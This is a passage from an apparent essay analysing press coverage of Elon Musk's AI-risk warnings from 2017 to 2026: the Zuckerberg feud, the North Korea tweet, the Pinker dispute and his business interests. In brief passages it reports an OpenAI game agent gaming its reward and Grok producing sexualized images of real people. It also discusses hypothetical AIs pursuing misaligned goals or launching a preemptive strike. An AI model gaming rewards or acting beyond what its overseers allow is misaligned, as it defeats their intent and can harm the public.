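Several writers treated the exchange as entertainment. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) opened with "Popcorn, please", and GeekWire also told readers to grab some. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* (2017) told everyone to stand back. Kennedy wanted a special edition of *Celebrity Deathmatch*, a television show in which clay models of celebrities fight to the death, and ended with "Fight!" *Elon Musk & Mark Zuckerberg argue over killer robots and AI* (Cafolla, 2017) called it the world's nerdiest fight. City A.M. put the two men in opposite corners of a boxing ring and let readers vote on whether Musk, Zuckerberg or AI would win.

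Other reports were more sober. AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) described a debate that had "turned personal". Lui's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (2017) summarized the video for Fortune. TheWrap (2017) interviewed people who worked in AI.

The table below covers twelve news articles from that week: these nine and the ones by Vanian, AIwire and the Los Angeles Times. They illustrate the coverage but are not a representative sample. All are in English, and some are included for their mocking language. An article counts as explaining the risk if it gives some reason why a very capable AI might harm people, beyond the idea that machines could rise up. A researcher's words count even if the writer took them from another outlet.

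| Article | How it presents the quarrel | Explains the risk? | Quotes a researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson, Fortune | "Popcorn, please" | No | No |
| GeekWire | "Grab some popcorn" | No | No |
| IBTimes UK | "Bun fight" | No | No |
| Kennedy, Silicon Republic | *Celebrity Deathmatch* | No | No |
| Cafolla, Dazed | "World's nerdiest fight" | No | No |
| City A.M. | "Geeky spat", boxing corners | No | Yes, LeCun |
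| Lui, Fortune | "Scorching criticism" | No | No |
| Los Angeles Times | Clash of two public personas | No | No |
| AFP | "Duel" that turned personal | Partly | No |
| AIwire | Debate that lacks specifics | Partly | Yes, Rodney Brooks |
| Vanian, Fortune | Optimist against pessimist | Yes | Yes, Pedro Domingos |
| TheWrap | Opposite ends of a spectrum | Yes | Yes, Sameer Singh |

Only two of the twelve articles explained the risk. Vanian repeated Musk's example of an AI that starts a war to raise a portfolio's value, and TheWrap's reporter wrote that machines beyond human intelligence might have objectives that differ from their creators'. AFP quoted Musk's fear that even a benign superintelligence would leave people "like a house cat", which describes how far ahead of people it would be but not how it would do harm. AIwire included his argument about companies racing each other, though mainly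 in connection with jobs.

None of the six joking articles explains the risk, and only City A.M. quotes a researcher. But the serious reports by Lui and the Los Angeles Times do neither. Nor do two news agency stories outside the table, one from Reuters in the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*Musk calls Zuckerberg's knowledge of robots 'limited'*) and one from Bloomberg on the South African site TechCentral. Short news reports of a quarrel may leave out the arguments behind it, whatever their tone.

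The articles also simplified both men's views. Five of the twelve repeated Musk's remark about robots killing people in the street. Only Lui, GeekWire and City A.M. reported that Zuckerberg had urged people to be careful about how they build AI, so readers of the other nine would have seen him as an optimist with no reservations.

Four articles quoted researchers, which counts against the claim that the feud kept experts out of the coverage, but all four researchers disagreed with Musk. Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told TheWrap that sentient or conscious AI was too far off to be worth thinking about, but Musk's concern does not depend on machines becoming conscious. TheWrap also interviewed Jack Clark of OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found, and Clark thought the worst case was very far off. None of the twelve articles quotes a researcher who shared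 Musk's concern, such as Stuart Russell. A reader would have concluded that a businessman disagreed with the whole field.

The coverage was personal. Besides the jokes about a fight, there was AIwire's mention of where the two men ranked among the world's richest people. Cafolla and Bloomberg's reporter both recalled that an explosion at SpaceX in 2016 had destroyed a satellite that Facebook planned to use. It is less clear that the feud made coverage of AI risk more personal than it would otherwise have been. Reporters had already compared Musk with Tony Stark in 2014, and one week of articles cannot show a trend. After Musk's speech to the governors, several outlets had consulted more researchers than most of these twelve did, but they had set out to find critics, so the comparison is not fair.

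### Personal brands and bad arguments

Ian Bogost, a media scholar at Georgia Tech, argued that the two men were protecting their personal brands rather than having a real debate. He made the case in an essay for The Atlantic, reprinted by Nextgov as *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017). In his view, Musk, who sold rockets, tunnels and electric cars, gained from looking like the inventor who saves the world from dangerous machines. Zuckerberg had to be an optimist because he needed his advertisers and billions of users to think of software as friendly.

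This account plausibly explains why each man liked his own position, and it gives readers a reason to discount what both men said. It cannot show who was right, since a person can profit from saying something true. The 2014 dinner is also evidence against the idea that Musk's warnings were only a performance, because he had no public audience to impress there.

Keiran Harris, an Australian writer, made a similar reply in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2017). Harris wrote that if Musk cared only about his brand, that would be a flaw in Musk but would have no bearing on AI safety. Harris was more worried by articles that dismissed the subject as silly, and responded by explaining the concern. People swat a mosquito at dinner without hating it, because its goals do not matter to them, and Harris argued that a superintelligence might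 be as indifferent to people.

Harris went too far in claiming that Musk and the other well-known worriers were "never talking about cartoonish killer robots", since Musk had used that image in front of the governors two weeks earlier. Still, the quarrel prompted an essay that explained the argument in more depth than Musk had that month.

### A book recommendation and an insult

Metz's article shows two of Musk's tweets with their counts as of June 2018. The 2014 tweet recommending Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 3,115 likes and 3,230 people "talking about this". The tweet mocking Zuckerberg had about 36,000 likes, more than eleven times as many, and 10,800 people talking about it, over three times as many.

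Musk's audience grew between his book recommendation in August 2014 and his tweet about Zuckerberg in July 2017, so the larger response to the later tweet doesn't show that the public preferred the feud. He had 10.6 million followers in July 2017, according to Samuelson. If he had about 900,000 in August 2014, the two tweets drew roughly the same number of likes per follower, and the book recommendation drew more than three times as much discussion per follower. Without the actual 2014 figure, we can't tell which tweet drew the stronger response relative to his audience.

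Twitter also replaced its "favorite" button with a heart-shaped "like" in 2015, which may have changed how readily people clicked it. The jibe was about another celebrity, and news sites reprinted it for days. A like can mean that someone found the line funny, so the figures measure attention and perhaps amusement, but not whether anyone became more or less worried about AI.

### "The Imperfect Messenger"

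Metz's June 2018 article was itself a story about two famous men, with killer robots in the headline. In a section headed "The Imperfect Messenger", Metz wrote that few people who had warned about AI had Musk's technical credibility or had spent as much time and money on the subject, and that perhaps nobody had such a complicated history with the technology. A few weeks after the dinner, for example, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

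The phone call is compatible with Musk's stated view, since he wanted safeguards for very capable systems and had no objection to AI that drives a car. But it makes him look inconsistent and could have reduced his credibility as a source, because readers may reasonably wonder how much he fears a technology he is hiring people to build.

Musk appears to have been less isolated than the 2017 coverage implied. In January 2017 he sat on a nine-person panel at a private meeting on AI in Pacific Grove, California, organized by the Future of Life Institute. The moderator asked each panelist whether superintelligence was possible. The other eight said yes, and Musk said no as a joke, which made the audience laugh. The panel does not represent the field, because the institute exists to study AI risks, but LeCun, Hassabis and Oren Etzioni were all at the meeting.

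Metz's article about the feud also explained part of the argument. He summarized it in one line, that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us", and referred to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But he later described a program that OpenAI had trained to win points in a boat-racing game, which won them by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. The program had no hostility to anyone. It did what its designers had rewarded, which was not what they wanted. This is a small, real example of the problem that the paper-clip story illustrates.

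Discussions of AI risk could also become personal without Musk's involvement. In March 2018, Rodney Brooks debated the subject with the writer Sam Harris at a conference in Palm Springs. Brooks told Harris, "This is something you have made up." Harris replied that he would take this personally if it made sense.

Allan Dafoe, who directed a program on the governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Metz that people could now talk about the risks of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction". This suggests that the quarrel had not made the subject seem trivial, but Dafoe did not credit Musk or the feud for the change. Metz's article suggests other causes, including AlphaGo, protests by Google employees against a Pentagon contract, and anger at Facebook over privacy and misinformation. Dafoe also worked at a research center devoted to such risks, and "the risks of AI" covers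 much more than extinction.

Etzioni, who argued against Sam Harris on stage in Palm Springs, said that the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. He and Dafoe may both have been right, because a subject can become respectable to discuss before most experts believe the warnings about it.

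## Musk's claim that AI was a bigger risk than North Korea

On August 2, 2017, Musk told investors that he wanted governments to understand AI better before making rules for it. On August 11, during the North Korean nuclear crisis, he wrote on Twitter, "If you're not concerned about AI safety, you should be ..."

Musk attached a photo of a poster that, according to Live Science, showed a pensive woman and the line "In the end the machines will win." The poster was about gambling, as Sulleyman (2017) pointed out in *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence*, so the machines were presumably slot machines.

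In another tweet from around the same time, reprinted in The Hill (2017), Musk celebrated a victory by OpenAI, the lab he had helped to found, as the "first ever to defeat world's best players in competitive eSports". He called the game "vastly more complex" than chess or Go. He also tweeted that nobody likes regulation, but that governments regulate cars, planes, food, drugs and everything else that endangers the public, and "AI should be too", without saying that a government should study AI first. He blamed the failure to recognize the danger on people "so convinced of their own intelligence" that they could not imagine anyone doing what they couldn't.

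### The week of the tweet

North Korea had just announced a plan to fire four missiles over Japan, to land 30 to 40 kilometers from Guam. Fortune (2017) reported that the plan was to be ready by mid-August and that Guam, a US territory with a military base, had about 163,000 people. President Trump had promised "fire and fury" if the threats continued, and then called US forces "locked and loaded", according to Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns Artificial Intelligence More Dangerous Than North Korea*. People who read Musk's tweet that weekend had reason to fear a nuclear war within days.

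The other event was a video game tournament. On August 11, OpenAI's bot beat former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage at Dota 2, a game in which players control fantasy heroes and fight over a map. The bot learned mainly by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. The lab also gave it some "coaching", such as lists of useful items to buy. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional on July 8. On August 10 it beat the top one-on-one player 6–0.

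Musk's remark about complexity was true of the full game, in which two teams of five choose from a hundred heroes, as OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) explains, but the bot played one-on-one. The day after the match, the blogger Alex Irpan guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that the bot could play only one hero, and only against an opponent using the same hero. Visitors to the tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, and some found ways to beat it, such as leading a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell.

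The bot's progress in those five weeks is some evidence for Musk's view that AI can improve faster than people expect. But a program that could beat a champion and still lose to an odd trick was far from superintelligence, and its victory had no obvious bearing on whether AI was more dangerous than North Korea.

### Probability times size

Musk's comparison makes sense as a claim about expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a 1% chance of a war that would kill one million people gives 10,000 expected deaths. A 0.01% chance that AI would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive gives 750,000, which is 75 times as many even though the war is 100 times as likely.

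These invented figures show only that a person can consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely and still call it the greater risk. With the same assumptions about the war, AI would be the greater risk at any probability of catastrophe above about one in 750,000.

But different guesses can easily reverse the ranking. A 10% chance of a war that kills ten million people gives one million expected deaths, which puts North Korea first. Analysts could compare the Guam crisis with earlier nuclear standoffs, but they had no record of AI catastrophes to estimate from. Multiplying a guessed probability by 7.5 billion people can make almost any imaginable way for the world to end look like the top priority. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the argument for the probability, and Musk's tweet didn't include such an argument.

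The two dangers also had different time scales. If the 1% chance of war applied to August 2017 alone, and the 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe was spread evenly over the next 50 years, AI's 750,000 expected deaths would come to 1,250 a month, an eighth of the figure for the war. Someone deciding what to worry about that month could reasonably have picked North Korea. Musk's point that regulation takes years is a good reason to start early on a distant danger, but it doesn't justify worrying less about a near one.

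Musk gave some of his reasons on September 4, when Twitter users raised North Korea again. According to Futurism's *AI Goes to War*, he wrote that launching a nuclear missile would be "suicide" for the country's leaders, because South Korea, the United States and China would invade at once. He also thought North Korea had no "entangling alliances" that could draw the rest of the world into a war. He therefore seems to have considered both how likely a nuclear attack was and how large a war could become.

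Neither point is fully convincing. The fear of invasion may deter a deliberate attack, but it does less to prevent a war that starts by mistake. North Korea has also had a defense treaty with China since 1961, although it was doubtful that China would honor it if North Korea started the war.

In September Musk also narrowed the claim, saying that North Korea should be low on the list of "civilizational existential risk". In August he had written only "risk", which readers could take to mean danger of any kind. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, since a regional war could kill millions of people without ending civilization.

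### What the headlines claimed

Sulleyman's article in The Independent was headlined with Musk's warning that people were "far more likely to be killed" by AI than by nuclear war with North Korea. INQUIRER.net's *Artificial Inteligence is deadlier than North Korea, Elon Musk warns* (2017) made it sound as if AI were already killing people. Musk had not said how likely either kind of death was.

The Independent's headline could still be correct in one sense. Under the invented figures, a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world has a one in 10,000 chance of dying in the AI catastrophe and a one in 750,000 chance of dying in the war. But most readers would probably take the headline to mean that an AI catastrophe was more likely than a war, and under the same figures it is 100 times less likely. People close to the war would also face a higher risk from it than the world average. If all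 one million deaths occurred among South Korea's roughly 50 million people, each of them would be twice as likely to die in the war as from AI.

Sulleyman's text was better than the headline because it presented the tweet as a claim about "risk" and mentioned the worry that people would be in trouble if machines' goals did not align with theirs. The Hill, Live Science, INQUIRER.net and Segarra's report for Fortune gave no reason why AI might be dangerous. INQUIRER.net instead cited an Oxford study as support for Musk, saying that AI would outdo humans at all tasks within 45 years. That study was a survey in which researchers gave even odds of this happening, and AI that capable would not necessarily be dangerous.

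### Mockery and defense

Jalopnik mocked Musk's tweet for comparing AI to "threat-of-the-week North Korea", and ended by asking readers whether they would rather die by nuclear vaporization or robot revolution. Its writer was as annoyed with politicians as with Musk, and wondered why American leaders seemed to be on Twitter begging North Korea to attack. Other people on Twitter replied that a nuclear war might wipe out humanity before AI could. A war with North Korea probably would not have killed everyone, but they were right that it could happen sooner than an AI catastrophe.

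The blog Afflictor objected to the values behind the comparison. Its author thought AI deserved attention but climate change was a far greater threat at the time. According to the post, Musk and Nick Bostrom held that a danger to the whole species takes precedence over disasters that might kill billions but leave survivors. The post called this view "insane and immoral".

The calculation above avoids this objection because it counts only deaths among people alive in 2017 and gives no extra weight to extinction. The objection applies instead to the view, common among people who study existential risk, that extinction is much worse than a disaster with a few survivors because it also prevents all future generations. Musk's phrase about civilizational risk suggests he had something like this view in mind. Whether the view is immoral depends on what people owe to those who do not yet exist, a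 question that can't be settled by estimating probabilities.

In *We Should Be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is*, Finlay and Cianciolo (2017) accepted that a nuclear conflict would kill millions and that AI would do nothing worse in the short term. They defended Musk's fear over the long term, but mostly for a different reason. They considered a robot takeover possible but fairly easy to foresee and prevent, and were more worried that software would gradually take over decisions about jobs, loans and insurance until people could no longer choose their own lives.

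The comparison was therefore a serious one that people could debate, but Musk presented it flippantly. He chose a joke poster, gave no reasons and posted the warning on the same night as he celebrated a video game victory. Some readers would have found any comparison with North Korea tasteless that week, but a short explanation would have given them something to answer besides the tone. The trivialization began with Musk's own post, not with his quarrel with Zuckerberg, which Segarra and Sulleyman both mentioned only as background.

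INQUIRER.net reported that users had shared Musk's tweet more than 12,000 times by August 16. The shares show that the tweet got attention, but not that users agreed with it, and the same is true of the likes for his jibe at Zuckerberg.

### The suspicion of publicity

Scripps News' *Elon Musk Says AI Poses More Risk Than North Korea* said that Musk seemed nervous about AI, "but not enough to stop developing it". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, suggested that his tweets "could amount to a publicity stunt" for OpenAI.

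Documents from Musk's later legal dispute with OpenAI show that he helped plan the demonstration. OpenAI (2024) published a July 13, 2017, message in which co-founder Greg Brockman reported that Musk had agreed to announce the bot around the tournament and had suggested an opponent. On the night of the victory, Musk emailed the lab's leaders that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. His lawyers stated that he had phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for discounted computing power for the project. After the win, he promised Nadella that he would "make sure people know about Microsoft's help", according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*.

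Musk clearly wanted people to notice the bot, but there is less reason to think he wrote the North Korea tweet to promote it. The tweet did not mention OpenAI or the game, and he had been making similar comparisons since 2014, before the lab existed. A warning about AI is also an awkward advertisement for a company that builds it, although it may help one that promises to build it safely. Morris (2017), in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*, raised this apparent contradiction and explained that OpenAI aimed to make AI safe and to influence the conditions under which others created it. Musk may well have wanted both to warn people and to promote the lab.

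### The weapons letter and the tweet about World War III

On August 20 a letter signed by Musk urged the United Nations to protect people from autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Killer robots* (2017), reported 116 signatories from 26 countries, all founders of robotics and AI companies. It named Toby Walsh, who had criticized Musk's speech to the governors, as a key organizer.

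The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) was about weapons that despots, terrorists or hackers might use against civilians, and it did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Its signatories are listed by country, with Musk well down among the Americans. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Stuart Russell also signed.

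Fortune nevertheless put Musk first in its headline, ahead of unnamed "AI Experts". The World Economic Forum republished the article as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017), a title that presented Musk, one of the signatories, as their leader. According to the article, the call for a ban came from the press release, and the letter itself was more cautious. Researchers had organized the warning and written about a much nearer danger than superintelligence, but Musk still got the credit. His name may have brought the letter more readers, though the headlines can't show how many.

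On September 4, the day after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, Musk responded to a report that Russian president Vladimir Putin had said the leader in AI would rule the world. Musk wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He added in a follow-up, reproduced in Gajanan's *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (2017), that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a preemptive strike was the most probable path to victory. SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017) called this his "latest bout of scaremongering".

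The two tweets describe different dangers. One is that countries afraid of falling behind in AI might go to war, even if no machine ever makes a decision. Musk had described a similar pressure to the governors, telling them that competition kept companies from slowing down. The other is that a machine might launch a strike, which would require both the authority to do so and a badly chosen goal. Either war would probably involve nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to treat AI and nuclear war as separate risks, as Musk had done in August. A national regulator like the one he had proposed in Providence would not be enough to stop a race between countries.

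Musk also predicted that governments would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary", as KERO's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* reported. He had expressed a similar fear in private on July 21, when he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI to two colleagues at OpenAI and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

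## Musk's later disputes, business interests and public standing

Musk's critics in 2017 mostly argued that he was wrong about AI. In February 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Musk did not believe his own warnings. Over the following years Musk's companies, and later his politics, gave people more reasons to question his motives.

### The argument with Steven Pinker

On a Wired podcast to promote *Enlightenment Now*, his book about human progress, Pinker said that if Musk "was really serious about the AI threat" he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker expected to be the first advanced AI people would see. *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* (Schilling, 2018) reports that Pinker also compared fears about AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, a date error that many people thought would crash computers on January 1, 2000. He called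 Musk's warnings hypocritical because Musk was "the world's most energetic purveyor" of AI.

Musk replied on Twitter on February 27 that humanity was in deep trouble if "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI. He said general AI has a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function". A utility function scores outcomes by how well they serve a system's goal. Musk did not explain "open-ended", but he probably meant a goal that a system can never finish pursuing, such as maximizing profit, unlike a car's goal of reaching an address.

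Musk was right to reject Pinker's main point. A person can fear superintelligence and still sell self-driving cars, because nobody expects a car to take over the world. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*, called Pinker's remark "deeply silly" for much the same reason. Musk's figure for the computing power general AI would "literally" have was less sound, because general AI did not exist in 2018 and nobody could know how much it would have.

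Schilling, a professor of management at New York University, defended the distinction by saying that narrow programs can get better at a task but cannot change their objective. That is true, but the usual argument about superintelligence does not require a machine to change its objective, since the paper-clip program causes harm by pursuing the one its designers chose.

Pinker made a better argument as a joke, when he pointed out that Musk did not worry about his cars deciding to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks". Engineers already build machines that reach a goal while respecting many limits, and they might go on doing so as the machines improve. The reply is that engineers learn from crashes, and a superintelligence might not give anyone that chance. Pinker was skeptical of such scenarios in general, and in an essay adapted from the book he put robots that enslave humanity on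 a list of "existential menaces" that he thought had recently grown too long.

Musk also did not address in his tweet whether work on narrow AI brings general AI closer. The two share researchers, chips and methods, and Morris conceded that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, might contribute something to general AI. If it does, Musk was helping to build what he feared, even though his cars were harmless in themselves.

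### South by Southwest

Two weeks later, on March 11, Musk explained the distinction better at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. He said narrow AI would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. Syrmopoulos quotes this in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, but the headline compares AI to nuclear weapons, as does that of Lepitak (2018), *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*. Musk had again given reporters a comparison that was easier to print than his argument, as he had in 2014 and 2017.

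His interviewer was Jonathan Nolan, a creator of *Westworld*, a television series about sentient machines that people abuse, with disastrous results. Musk said he was "really quite close" to the cutting edge of AI and that it scared the hell out of him. According to the festival's own account (SXSW, 2018), he cited AlphaGo as evidence of rapid progress. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in about 70 hours.

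A Go program is narrow AI, like the software that drives a car. It can still be evidence about general AI if the same learning method works on other problems, and the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed that the method offered a path to superintelligence, as Metz reported that June. But if progress in a board game is a warning about general AI, the gap between narrow and general AI is smaller than Musk's reply to Pinker implied.

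Asked why he disagreed with the optimists, Musk said, "Experts think they know more than they do." He added that clever people dislike the idea of a machine being smarter than they are. This is a guess about their motives, and no better than Pinker's guess about Musk's. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, had argued on the festival's first day that AI would do good if people intended it to. His argument does not answer Musk either, since the makers of the paper-clip program also had good intentions.

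Musk told the audience that AI "needs a body that has oversight", then asked in the same answer why there was no "regulatory insight". In August 2017 he had been careful to tell investors that he wanted insight, not oversight. Because he now used both words, his listeners could not tell whether he wanted an agency to study AI companies or one to control them.

### How AI researchers saw Musk by 2020

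Senior people in the industry kept dismissing Musk. In May 2018 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a conference in Paris that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI, according to 9to5Google's *Talking Schmidt* (2018). TNW (2020) reported that Yann LeCun of Facebook had called Musk "nuts" for wanting regulation.

In May 2020 the business channel CNBC granted AI researchers anonymity and asked what they thought of Musk, and *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism* (Smith, 2020) repeats several of their answers. An executive at an AI company said that a large proportion of the community considered Musk "a negative distraction". The executive thought Musk alternated between worrying about the technology and hyping it, and gave the public an unrealistic idea of how advanced it was. A researcher at a British university disliked him "because he makes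 up such nonsense", but admitted that he also "delivers such extraordinary things".

A few anonymous interviews cannot establish what most researchers thought. The executive's company might have worked for one of Musk's businesses, which explains the anonymity but makes the claim harder to assess. The complaint about worry and hype is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who expects AI to advance very quickly will naturally be both impressed and frightened by it.

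Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, responded to the CNBC article under his own name. He tweeted that Musk "has no idea what he is talking about" when discussing AI, that there was no such thing as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that nobody was near matching human intelligence. In a second tweet, on May 13, he called AGI a meaningless concept and said that Musk's talk of machines taking over distracted people from real issues such as fairness.

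Pesenti's claims do not fit together well. If researchers were far from matching human intelligence, then matching it is a meaningful idea, and people can ask what would happen afterward. His case on fairness was stronger, because biased software was already affecting people in 2020, but he offered no evidence that Musk's warnings drew attention away from that problem.

Musk could have made these points himself, but the next day he replied only "Facebook sucks". LeCun then noted that Tesla's engineers relied on PyTorch, a free software library developed by Facebook's researchers. Readers had at least learned a distinction from Musk's reply to Pinker, whereas this exchange gave them an insult and a retort about software. The Independent put the insult in its headline. This is a clear case of a personal quarrel displacing the argument about risk, and Musk was responsible for much of that.

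The complaint about hype returned in 2022, after Musk predicted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. A commentary in Fortune (2022) said Musk had "misled the public about how far we still have to go" and recalled the self-driving taxis he had promised. Analytics India Magazine's *AGI is Musk's Top Concern But Not Really* quoted Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a "symbiosis between Elon and the press that annoys many AI researchers". The taxis were late, and he had also predicted in Austin that autonomous cars would be on the road by 2019. But his AGI forecast has held up much better than his critics expected. By September 2026 the head of a leading AI company was warning that models might be able to take over the entire internet within a year.

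### Musk's business interests

Pinker based his charge of hypocrisy on Tesla. Metz reported that Tesla's Autopilot was in use during two fatal crashes, one in Florida in May 2016 and one in March 2018. Drivers who use it must keep watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated both crashes and concluded that the drivers had relied on the system too much and that Tesla had not done enough to prevent this.

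On an earnings call in 2018, Musk criticized the news media for ignoring the deaths that autonomous technology could prevent. Zuckerberg had made almost the same argument against Musk a year earlier. But the crashes lent some support to Rodney Brooks's demand that regulators start with Teslas. They also show that Musk accepted risks in his own product that he would probably have asked a regulator to examine in someone else's.

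In 2017 Musk recruited Andrej Karpathy, a research scientist at OpenAI, to lead Tesla's work on computer vision. Musk was then one of the two chairmen of OpenAI, whose explicit goal, in Metz's words, was to create superintelligence "with safeguards".

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. AIWS (2018), a project on AI and society, repeated the public explanation that Tesla's own AI research created a conflict of interest. In 2024, OpenAI published a different account, in which Musk had wanted either full control of the lab or a merger with Tesla, and left when he got neither. OpenAI was in a legal dispute with Musk by then and had reasons to make him look bad. Both accounts may be true, and in both his commercial interests had become hard to separate from his safety project.

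Of Musk's businesses, Neuralink, his brain-implant company, comes closest to selling a remedy for the danger he described. When asked at the private meeting in Pacific Grove in January 2017 how people could live alongside superintelligence, Musk said they needed a direct connection between brains and machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, with $100 million in funding. In Austin he called for "close coupling" between human and digital minds. Fear of AI might increase demand for such a product. But Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, two years before he founded Neuralink, so the company cannot be why he started issuing warnings.

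In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for every AI lab to pause training its most powerful systems for six months. Nevada business records show that he had registered xAI, the AI company that makes the chatbot Grok, on March 9, about two weeks before the letter appeared. The timing looks bad because a pause would have held back OpenAI and Google while a newcomer caught up. In June, Musk said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). This could reflect resignation, since he had complained in 2018 that nobody listened, but it could also mean that he risked nothing by signing.

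Musk's defenders can reply that insiders know more about an industry than outsiders, and that someone who expects others to build a dangerous technology may do better to join them and influence how it is built. Metz gave some support to the claim about insiders when he wrote that Musk's critics in the industry seemed to be moving toward Musk's view, since both DeepMind and OpenAI had set up safety research groups. But other insiders saw the same technology and were not alarmed, so inside knowledge alone could not settle in 2018 whether alarm was justified.

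The second half is harder to defend because Musk himself told the governors that companies were racing each other. Even a well-intentioned new laboratory adds a competitor to that race, and Musk helped start two. For the strategy to work, his lab has to be noticeably safer than its rivals or influence how they behave. Musk said in 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. But being interesting does not guarantee safety, since scientists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments.

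xAI's record does not help his case. Around the start of 2026, users could get Grok to undress real people, including children, in pictures. According to the technology blog Techdirt, a severe critic of Musk, he joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and only later said that people who misused it would "suffer consequences". Victims have sued xAI.

In another lawsuit, civil rights and environmental groups accuse xAI of running gas turbines for a Memphis-area data center without the required permits. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in June 2026, arguing that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security, as Techdirt reported. Both cases concern harm to the public from an AI company that moved fast and dealt with objections later, though neither concerns superintelligence. Musk had told the governors that companies behave this way when nobody regulates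 them.

Musk's business interests should count more against his later warnings than his early ones. He gave his 2014 warnings before he had an AI lab, and they annoyed people he wanted to hire. By March 2023, he stood to gain from the pause he was asking for.

### Public standing and partisanship

In 2018 Musk was also involved in two controversies unrelated to AI. He called a British caver who had helped rescue a boys' football team in Thailand a "pedo guy", and he paid $20 million to settle a fraud case over a tweet about taking Tesla private. These episodes may have hurt his credibility on other subjects, but the best national figures on his popularity come from much later and can't be used to measure the effect of the events of 2018.

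Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) surveyed 5,086 US adults between January 27 and February 2, 2025. Only 3% had never heard of Musk. In the table, each party's supporters include people who lean toward that party.

| | Musk: favorable | Musk: unfavorable | Zuckerberg: favorable | Zuckerberg: unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% | 54% | about 25% | about 67% |
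| Republicans | 73% | 24% | 34% | about 60% |
| Democrats | 12% | 85% | 17% | 76% |

More people disliked Musk than liked him, but he was more popular than Zuckerberg, who had called warnings like Musk's about AI irresponsible. However, more adults had a very unfavorable view of Musk (36%) than of Zuckerberg (26%). Among adults under 30, 67% viewed Musk unfavorably, as did nearly half of Republicans in that age group.

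In Pew's survey, Republicans and Democrats differed by 61 points in their favorable views of Musk but by only 17 in their views of Zuckerberg. The difference is very likely political, since both men were famous technology billionaires and dislike of billionaires cannot explain it. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and when Pew did its interviews he was running the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting federal agencies. His disputes over AI had not followed party lines. When he warned governors about AI in Providence in 2017, a Democrat admired the warning most and a Republican challenged it.

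Pew did not ask whether people believed Musk about AI, and someone can despise his politics but still think he understands technology. Experiments that show people a video of Musk are better evidence of his influence. Still, he is a risky choice to deliver a warning that needs support from both parties when 85% of one party dislikes him.

In a review of academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call the alliance between Musk and Trump perhaps the most striking example of such thinking meeting political power. However, there is little sign that Trump adopted Musk's fears. Trump's administration backed xAI's turbines, and in September 2026 he attacked the idea of slowing AI down.

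Musk then spent about $500 million on the midterm elections of November 2026, in which many of the candidates he supported lost. Later that month he told a New York Times conference, "I'm not MAGA", and said he felt "foolish" about the money, according to *CNN Data Guru Highlights MAGA's Shocking -41 Net Approval Rating* (Bahney, 2026). That rating, from October, measures approval of Trump's movement, not of Musk, but CNN's analyst thought it explained why Musk was leaving. YouGov's *Elon Musk popularity & fame* ranks Musk as the seventh most popular business figure on its British site, but that rank does not measure how many people dislike him. He may now lose support among some Republicans without regaining any among Democrats.

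### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

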